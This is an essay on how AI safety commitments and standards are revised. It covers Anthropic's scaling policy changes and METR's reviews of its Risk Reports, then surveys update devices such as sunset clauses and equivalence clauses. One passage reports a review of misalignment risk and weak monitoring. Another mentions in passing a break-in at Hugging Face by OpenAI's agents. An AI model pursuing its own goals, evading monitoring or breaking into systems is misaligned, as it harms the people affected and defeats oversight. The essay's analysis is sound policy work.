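Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, suspects that the promises helped Anthropic recruit safety-minded people and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If so, the harm from a weak promise includes any laws that legislators didn't pass because they believed companies had already restrained themselves.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes part of this. He says the company expected its voluntary commitments to make similar laws more likely by showing that the commitments worked. But he concedes that many employees, himself included, made the commitments sound far firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgment.

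Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it, so the dispute is mostly about what a company's promise is worth if the company can rewrite it. Such a promise is still worth something. If breaking a safety promise would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust, staff and customers, the company will build a promised safeguard that costs $200 million, much as Anthropic built safeguards for level 3, but it will not keep a promise to pause that costs $5 billion. Easy revision therefore weakens the most expensive promises first, and these may be the ones that matter in a dangerous situation.

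How much breaking a promise hurts a company depends on how angry people get, and Mowshowitz points out that this anger was the old policy's only enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. If they did, Anthropic could correct mistakes more easily, but it would also face less backlash for backing away from its commitments.

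### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund published their analysis on GovAI's research blog, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied the details. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return.

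They particularly value the Risk Reports, because these cover models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to go ahead. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also suggest commitments it could easily have made, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

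Williams and Freund welcome the rewriting itself. They don't expect current safety frameworks to stay fit for purpose, and warn that the industry "shouldn't settle prematurely on a specific approach". They hope other companies will adopt Risk Reports and roadmaps, but fear that some will cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing anything more. Their hope conflicts slightly with their warning, because if 11 companies copied the new format in 2026, as they copied the old one, the industry would settle on it before anybody knew whether it worked.

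### What the laws fixed

Anthropic was able to replace the first version of its policy even after legislation had been based on it. SB 53 was already law when version 3.0 appeared. The laws require companies to publish a framework for severe risks, but mostly let each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic could therefore change nearly everything in its policy and still have the kind of document they require.

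Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a document separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, while California's definition begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Keeping two documents makes revision easier, because Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary policy without changing the compliance document that regulators check. But if regulators apply SB 53's duty to follow a published framework only to the compliance document, the law won't require Anthropic to keep the more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy. A company that could face penalties for breaking its own framework also has a reason to promise little in it.

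Thomas considers the outcome a partial success for voluntary commitments. Companies tried out precise if-then rules and found, while the rules were still voluntary, that nobody could set good thresholds years in advance. If California had copied Anthropic's levels into SB 53, the legislature would have had to fix them.

But a law would also have removed Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pause. The company said it couldn't hold back alone, and a law would have held its competitors back too. Leaving the content open avoided locking in doubtful thresholds, but it left each company to keep the hardest promises on its own. Williams and Freund therefore conclude that a company with this problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

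The law may still have locked in the requirement to publish a framework. If published policies turned out to control the risk poorly, companies in California would have to keep writing them until the legislature changed the law. So far that seems a minor drawback, since outsiders can at least notice when a company changes a published framework.

People's expectations were the stronger obstacle to change. Thomas recalls that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, about 13 months before it appeared. No law, auditor or committee prevented an earlier revision. A reputation for keeping promises slowed it, and whether that delay was useful depends on how good the old rules were.

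### Whether the replacement works

Version 3.0 relies on disclosure instead of the old policy's threat to stop, so its value depends on whether the Risk Reports are accurate and whether anyone can check them. METR has now reviewed parts of two of these reports.

Anthropic's first Risk Report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

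The second Risk Report came out in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the report's argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

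The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. These terms improved while they were finishing. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that from 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and had no veto over their published risk analysis.

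METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November and based on deeper access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and said that Anthropic's report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

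Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could state its overall conclusions freely and listed what it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. The filing came five days after METR's review, though nothing public shows that the review prompted it.

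Defenders and critics of version 3.0 can both cite this episode. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, crossing a similar threshold would have required Anthropic to either secure its models against state-backed theft or pause. Defenders can say that Anthropic admitted the crossing because doing so no longer triggered those requirements. Critics can reply that Anthropic removed the requirements less than nine months before they would have applied. Both accounts can be true, and the second is a serious concern for anyone who hoped the old policy would slow the company down.

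The reviews clearly improve what the public knows, but they don't give METR or anyone else the power to delay a model. Version 3.4 promises a delay if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. However, Anthropic judges that evidence itself, and the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. When version 3.0 appeared, Chris Painter of METR warned that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

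### Telling learning from retreat

A revision looks more like learning than weakening if the company gives its reasons before the old rule starts to constrain it, outsiders review the change, and the new rule protects people at least as well as the old one.

Timing is the easiest of these to check, because companies date their policies. A reason offered after a missed deadline may be perfectly good, but the company would have had a motive to find one anyway. Applied to Anthropic, the tests about timing and protection give mixed results:

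| Change | Did the reasons come before the rule would bind? | Protection under the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months instead of three (October 2024) | No, they followed a missed deadline | Fewer tests, possibly better ones |
| Exemption for sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Only just, if at all | Less |
| Removal of the entry-level researcher threshold (February 2026) | Only just | Regular reports replace a required safety case |
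| End of the pause promise (February 2026) | Yes, by some months | Less against future models, with more disclosure |
| Trust's power to request outside reviews (April 2026) | Yes | More |

Anthropic's procedure does not require outside review of policy changes. The chief executive and the responsible officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. By the time METR reviews a Risk Report, a new threshold is already in force. Anthropic could ask a reviewer to comment on each proposed change before it takes effect. That would have been useful in July 2026, when the company redefined its AI research threshold a week before the cutoff date for its next Risk Report.

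Protection is the hardest thing to compare, because a promise to stop and a promise to report serve different purposes. One way is to compare what each policy would have required in a particular situation. For the acceleration that Anthropic announced in November, the old policy was stricter. But Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would have paused. If they were right, the old policy offered little more protection in practice than the new one, and the public would have learned less about the risk under the old policy.

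That is a guess about what a company would have done, and no one can test it under the old policy anymore. But Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself.

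## Ways to keep a safety standard current

Drafters can write rules for updating a safety standard into the standard itself, or into the law that relies on it. The result is something between Anthropic's safety policy, which the company could rewrite whenever it liked, and a confirmed ISO standard, which a committee can leave unchanged for 12 years. Most of these methods come from medicine, cryptography and fire safety, and each has a typical way of failing.

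### Scheduled reviews

The usual way to keep a standard current is to set a date by which someone must review it. How often it needs review depends on how quickly it becomes outdated, which researchers have rarely measured. One exception is *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001), which examined 17 medical guidelines from a US government agency by searching for newer evidence and asking clinical experts whether the advice still held. According to *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*, 13 of the 17 needed updating. The researchers estimated that 90 percent of such guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but that half were outdated after 5.8 years.

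*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explains that the researchers who advised reassessing guidelines every three years based this on the cautious end of their estimate of when the first tenth would be outdated.

A simple formula shows what a review interval achieves. Suppose a standard is equally likely to become outdated in any month, at a rate of *h* per year, and a committee reviews it every *T* years. The chance that it is still valid *t* years after a review is e^(−*ht*). Averaged over the whole interval, the share of time it is valid is:

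(1 − e^(−*hT*)) / (*hT*)

The rate *h* is 0.693 divided by the half-life, the time after which half of such standards are outdated. The table compares a half-life of one year, which is plausible for a named AI test, with the 5.8 years for medical guidelines:

| Time between reviews | Share of time outdated, half-life 1 year | Share of time outdated, half-life 5.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15% | 3% |
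| 1 year | 28% | 6% |
| 2 years | 46% | 11% |
| 5 years | 72% | 25% |
| 12 years | 88% | 47% |

These figures optimistically assume that reviewers immediately find and fix every problem. If a yearly review catches an outdated test only half the time, a test with a one-year half-life is outdated 52 percent of the time, which is more than it would be with a thorough review every two years. A committee with a small budget may do better to review less often and more carefully.

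The constant rate is doubtful too. It implies that 65 percent of guidelines would still be valid after 3.6 years, given a half-life of 5.8 years, but the researchers found that 90 percent were. Guidelines apparently stayed valid for a while and then became outdated at fairly similar ages, perhaps because contrary evidence takes time to build up. If AI standards age this way, a standard that a committee confirms unchanged needs its next review after a shorter interval than the last one. ISO's new rules instead allow a longer wait after a confirmation than before the first review.

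Many reviews never happen. The common advice is to check guidelines every three years, but *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a search for guidelines on psychological care for people with cancer, excluded more documents for going ten years without a revision than for any other reason. Many of the organisations that produce guidelines can't afford to keep them up to date.

### Reviews triggered by events

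Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that a review set for a fixed date can waste money in a field that changes slowly and come too late in one that changes quickly. The alternative is to start a review in response to an event, such as an accident or every model passing a test.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods. A company that signs must reassess its safety framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Serious incidents and near misses can be grounds, even if they involve another company's similar model. By this rule, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have required several companies to reassess their frameworks.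 But each company judges for itself whether its grounds are reasonable.

A saturated test is a more objective trigger, because anyone can check the scores. The score chosen as the trigger determines how much time is left to replace the test. If leading models keep improving at their recent rate, the curve used earlier for test scores implies that a test on which the best model scores 80 percent has about 14 months left before scores reach 98 percent and stop distinguishing between models. At 90 percent, it has about nine months. Either is enough time for a small expert group to find a replacement, but not for a committee that needs three years.

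Outside experts can also be given the power to prompt regulators to act. The EU has a panel of up to 60 independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to dangers from general-purpose models. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that the Commission planned to start acting on these alerts that August, a year before its enforcement powers began. But according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the members were appointed only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten months.

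Insurers might be more reliable, because they lose money when a standard fails to prevent accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurance bodies maintain standards for AI agents and update them as incident trends change. It cites a project in which pooled data from medical malpractice claims helped reduce deaths sharply. However, claims data lags behind the technology. According to the same paper, the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, so a year-old claim involves agents that could complete tasks only about an eighth as long as today's agents can.

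The main weakness of event triggers is that they depend on a visible failure, and a weak safety test may not visibly fail until someone is harmed. A standard therefore also needs reviews at fixed dates.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. This shifts the burden of argument to the people who want to keep the rule, rather than leaving it with those who want change, as an ordinary review does.

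An expiry date is useful when a test gives false assurance, but dangerous when the rule is merely weak. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute in Congress, although hardly anybody had argued that it should end. Congress revived it in November, but only for a few months. If a testing duty had an expiry date, an AI company that disliked it would only need to get its renewal delayed, which is usually easier than getting the duty repealed.

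Legislators can also weaken a sunset clause so much that it has little effect. The Commission's power to update parts of the AI Act lasts five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The yearly review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses continues only while that power lasts, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*.

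For AI testing, letting only part of the rule expire would be safer. A law could permanently require developers to test for dangerous abilities, but let a particular test count as proof of compliance for only two years. If nobody renewed the test, developers would lose a convenient way to comply, but the requirement would still protect the public.

### A stable core with separate annexes

Different parts of a standard become outdated at different rates. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* uses a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations to raise the question of how many must be wrong before the whole document needs replacing. If each recommendation has a 2 percent chance of becoming outdated in a year, there is a 53 percent chance that at least one will. A long document almost always contains something wrong, and reopening all of it every time would be exhausting.

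Drafters can put the lasting duties in a core text and the details in annexes that can be amended more quickly. The main text of the EU AI Act sets the duties for high-risk systems, and an annex lists the uses that count as high-risk under eight headings, such as employment and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use under an existing heading if it is at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a new heading or banning a practice requires new legislation.

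An annex that is easier to amend than the main text helps only if drafters put the right provisions in it. California put its compute threshold, which ages quickly, in the statute's definition of a frontier model, where only the legislature can change it. The opposite mistake is to put a decision about how much risk is acceptable in an annex because it is expressed as a number. If safeguards apply to models that pass 40 exercises, for example, raising the pass mark to 60 can exempt a whole generation of models. The names of tests, the tools and the number of attempts belong in an annex, but changes that weaken protection should go through the slower procedure.

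### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause lets a company use a different method if it can show that the method protects people at least as well. Fire and building codes have long had such clauses, so an architect can use a new material before the code mentions it. In AI testing, a clause like this would let a developer replace an accepted test with a proven alternative and keep whatever legal protection the standard gives, which would remove the penalty for being the first to switch.

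The EU's code contains a mild version. Samwald and colleagues write that alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety results more efficiently should count as advances and be considered for wider use. This is in the introductory recitals rather than the commitments, so it guides how officials read the code but does not entitle any company to an answer.

A developer can also decline to sign the code and prove compliance another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that these developers compare their measures with the code's and explain any gaps. It also warns that they may face more requests for information and model access. An unfamiliar method therefore takes more work to defend, even where the law permits it.

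California's SB 53 applies equivalence to whole rules instead of methods. A state office can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter, and must withdraw its acceptance if that stops being true (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This avoids duplicate reports but doesn't help a laboratory that wants to use a better test.

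The hard part is proving that a new test is equivalent to the accepted one. Suppose evaluators train models with hidden hacking abilities and count how many each test uncovers, and the accepted test finds half. To show with ordinary statistical confidence that a new test is no more than 10 percentage points worse, they would need about 310 hidden abilities for each test. That is feasible for automated tests but not for an eight-week study with volunteers. For such slow studies, a regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or admit very few alternatives.

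If each new test is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, five replacements could leave a much weaker test than the original. Researchers who compare new drugs with existing ones call this problem "biocreep". Comparing each new test with the first accepted test, as well as with the latest, would prevent most of it.

### Planned retirement

NIST's withdrawal of SHA-1 shows how a standards body can retire a method that thousands of organisations depend on. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. It is safe for digital signatures only if nobody can produce two files with the same fingerprint. NIST adopted SHA-1 in 1995. Ten years later, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described an attack that would take about 2,000 times fewer steps than trying files at random.

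In 2006 NIST told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new digital signatures after 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. In 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. In December 2022 NIST announced that agencies must stop using SHA-1 altogether by the end of 2030.

Although the final date is 25 years after the attack, NIST ended the most dangerous use first, prohibiting SHA-1 for new signatures more than three years before anyone publicly demonstrated a collision. It could do this because a replacement, SHA-2, had been available since 2002 and mathematicians could estimate how much the attack weakened SHA-1. The remaining uses were less exposed, and some were built into equipment that lasts for decades.

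An AI standards body may have no replacement ready when a test fails, and can rarely tell how much protection has been lost. But developers replace models far more often than banks replace hardware, so switching to a new test could take only months. During the switch, evaluators could run both tests on the same models so that regulators could compare new scores with old ones.

### Which edition a law refers to

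All these methods can be useless if a law cites an old edition of the standard, as happened with OSHA's chemical limits. The law can avoid this by using an undated reference, which points to whichever edition is current.

The legal objection to undated references, which adopt whatever edition of a standard is current, is that they let a private body change people's legal duties without a vote by anyone they elected. The US Supreme Court struck down a law in 1936 partly because it let some coal producers and miners set terms that bound the rest of the industry. US federal agencies may therefore refer only to the particular edition they have approved, and state courts have often rejected undated references. The practical objection is that a company could be breaking the law within days because a committee it had never heard of published a new edition.

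The objection is weaker when the standard is only one way to comply, since companies can ignore a new edition and show compliance another way. Harmonised standards in the EU are optional in this way, but the Commission still normally lists each new edition separately.

A compromise is to keep the dated reference but give the regulator a deadline of, say, 90 days after each new edition to adopt all, part or none of it and publish its reasons. A public official would still decide, so the constitutional problem mostly disappears, but the regulator could no longer keep the old edition without explaining why.

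### Powers to update without a new law

Legislators can also let a public authority change technical details itself. The EU calls such a change a delegated act. The Commission consults experts and adopts the new text, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10^25 operations, for example when algorithms or hardware improve. France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission still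 hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was unchanged in September.

There is pressure to raise the threshold, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it or add other criteria. Updates can weaken or strengthen a standard, and the companies that must comply with it have the most reason to ask for them.

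California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year (*SB 1047*). SB 53 gives officials less power, since the Department of Technology only recommends changes. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. That requirement is sensible now that public estimates of training computation have turned out to be unreliable.

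| Provision | Who can make the change | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: compute threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | Unchanged in September |
| AI Act: list of high-risk uses | The Commission, by delegated act | Reviewed once, in May, with no change proposed |
| AI Act: banned practices | The European Parliament and member states, by legislation | One ban added in July |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office reviews it at least every two years, and companies then choose whether to sign the new text | No new edition reported; first review due by 2027 |
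| SB 53: definitions | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| SB 53: company frameworks | Each large developer, with a yearly review and published reasons for material changes | In force since January |

In its first yearly review of the EU AI Act, the European Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents and found that the Act did not ban systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse (*Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026)). The European Parliament and the member states have since added a ban by amending the Act, the most difficult way to update it. The ban takes effect in December 2026. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes it as the first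 substantive change to the Act.

The review may have had little to do with the amendment. Its incident data ended in May 2025 and it came out a year later, by which time the amendment was already under negotiation. Most governments that the Commission consulted thought it too early to change either list. Still, the EU passed a law on a subject that angered the public, while a power over the compute threshold that was easier to use went unused. A quick procedure evidently isn't enough if nobody with influence wants a change, or if those who want one disagree about its direction.

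A stricter edition of the code of practice might lose some signatories, because companies that signed the first edition are only invited to sign the next and can withdraw at any time. The AI Office can also adjust how companies apply the existing text, which is faster than producing a new edition, but people who read only the code won't know about the changes. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the office discussed clauses that let a developer proceed because competitors are deploying unsafe systems, and said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

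Requiring companies to explain changes is a more modest approach and perhaps a more dependable one. The code requires a version number, a date and an account of how and why a framework changed, and companies must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. Neither this rule nor California's similar one stops a company from weakening its framework, but both make it harder to do so quietly.

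### Standing boards and competing regulators

Someone has to operate these devices after a standard is published, and a committee that has disbanded can't. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, go further, arguing that writing fixed audit standards for AI does harm because inconsistent documents multiply and soon become outdated. An audit standard written for ChatGPT at its launch would have been wholly inadequate by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had changed the underlying model and added images. Early auditors of text models also didn't consider that other people would soon build those models into agents that carry out plans.

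One proposal is for a permanent board that develops and updates audit methods, covers the whole development process and a company's safety culture, and involves the people AI systems affect. Its models include the boards that set accounting standards. The American one has seven full-time members, who have to cut their ties with former employers. Such a board can act on a problem within months, and a company can't gain votes by sending more staff. But it also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it adopts a bad method, everyone ends up with that method.

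The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a competitive alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete by finding better or cheaper methods. Several methods would be in use at once, so a mistake by one regulator would not necessarily affect every company.

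In a regulatory market, companies may choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks before 2008 could shop for favourable credit ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit the regulators and revoke the licences of those that fall short. That works if failures are frequent enough to count. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a poor regulator's have 2 percent. After five years, the good regulator has about a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the poor one about 90 percent, so the government can learn almost nothing from their records about which is better. Regulatory markets therefore look much more promising for everyday harms, such as agents leaking customers' data, than for the rare disasters that frontier safety standards mainly address.

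### Which harm each device addresses

Most of these methods address obsolescence, but some make entrenchment worse. Suppose ten standards affect AI developers, and taking a full part in one review uses 300 hours of an expert's time. If each standard is reviewed every five years, a company needs about a third of one employee's time to take part in them all. With yearly reviews it needs nearly two full-time employees, which is negligible for a large developer but almost a tenth of the staff at a company of 20. More frequent reviews could therefore keep standards current while giving the largest companies more control over them.

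| Device | Main use against outdated methods | Effect on established companies' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Finds gradual ageing | Increases it if reviews are frequent and unpaid |
| Event trigger | Responds to visible failures | Reduces it if outsiders can start a review |
| Sunset clause | Removes methods nobody will defend | Either way; renewal is another chance to lobby |
| Core and annexes | Confines revision to what has aged | Reduces the work of taking part, but annexes attract less scrutiny |
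| Equivalence clause | Admits better methods early | Reduces it if newcomers can afford the proof |
| Planned retirement | Makes switching orderly | Small, unless the new method needs scarce facilities |
| Undated reference | Brings new editions into law | Increases it if companies control the committee |
| Delegated updating | Avoids waiting for legislation | Depends on who lobbies the authority |
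| Standing board or licensed regulators | Keeps somebody responsible | Reduces it if members or regulators are independent |

Equivalence clauses reduce entrenchment the most, because they let a small company use a cheaper method without first persuading a committee of its competitors. Paying independent committee members and replacing them regularly also helps. Shekelle and colleagues suggested rotating the members of medical guideline panels and having experts who did not write the guideline review it periodically.

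### An example clause

The following clause combines most of these devices in a standard on testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The numbers are illustrative. The review interval is based on an assumed half-life of about a year for a named test, and the 80 percent trigger is meant to give the panel time to find a replacement.

1. **Duty.** Before releasing a model, and every six months while it is in use, the developer shall find out whether the model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and shall let an independent evaluator check the result.
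2. **Accepted tests.** Annex A lists accepted tests. A developer that runs a listed test as described is presumed to have used an adequate method. The presumption does not apply if the developer knows of evidence that the test understates its model's abilities.
3. **Review.** The panel shall review each listed test every 12 months. It shall also begin a review within 14 days if models from two developers score above 80 percent, if a model that the test cleared takes part in an attack, or if anyone submits credible evidence that models recognise the test. It shall decide within 60 days and publish its reasons.
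4. **Expiry.** A listing ends after 24 months unless the panel renews it. The duty in paragraph 1 continues.
5. **Equivalence.** A developer may use another test if an independent evaluator shows that it uncovers hidden abilities at least as well as the listed test did when the panel first accepted it. The panel shall answer within 60 days, pay for the comparison if the applicant is a small company, and add a successful test to Annex A for everyone to use.
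6. **Retirement.** When it replaces a test, the panel shall set an end date no more than six months away and have both tests run on at least five models before then. It may suspend a test immediately if the test gives false assurance.
7. **Panel.** The panel has seven paid members with fixed terms of four years. No more than two may work for AI developers or receive money from them. Developers fund the panel in proportion to their revenue.
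8. **Use in law.** A law that refers to this standard should name a dated edition of paragraphs 1 to 8. Changes to Annex A take legal effect when the regulator approves them, and it should decide within 30 days. A change that lowers the level of protection requires a public consultation first.
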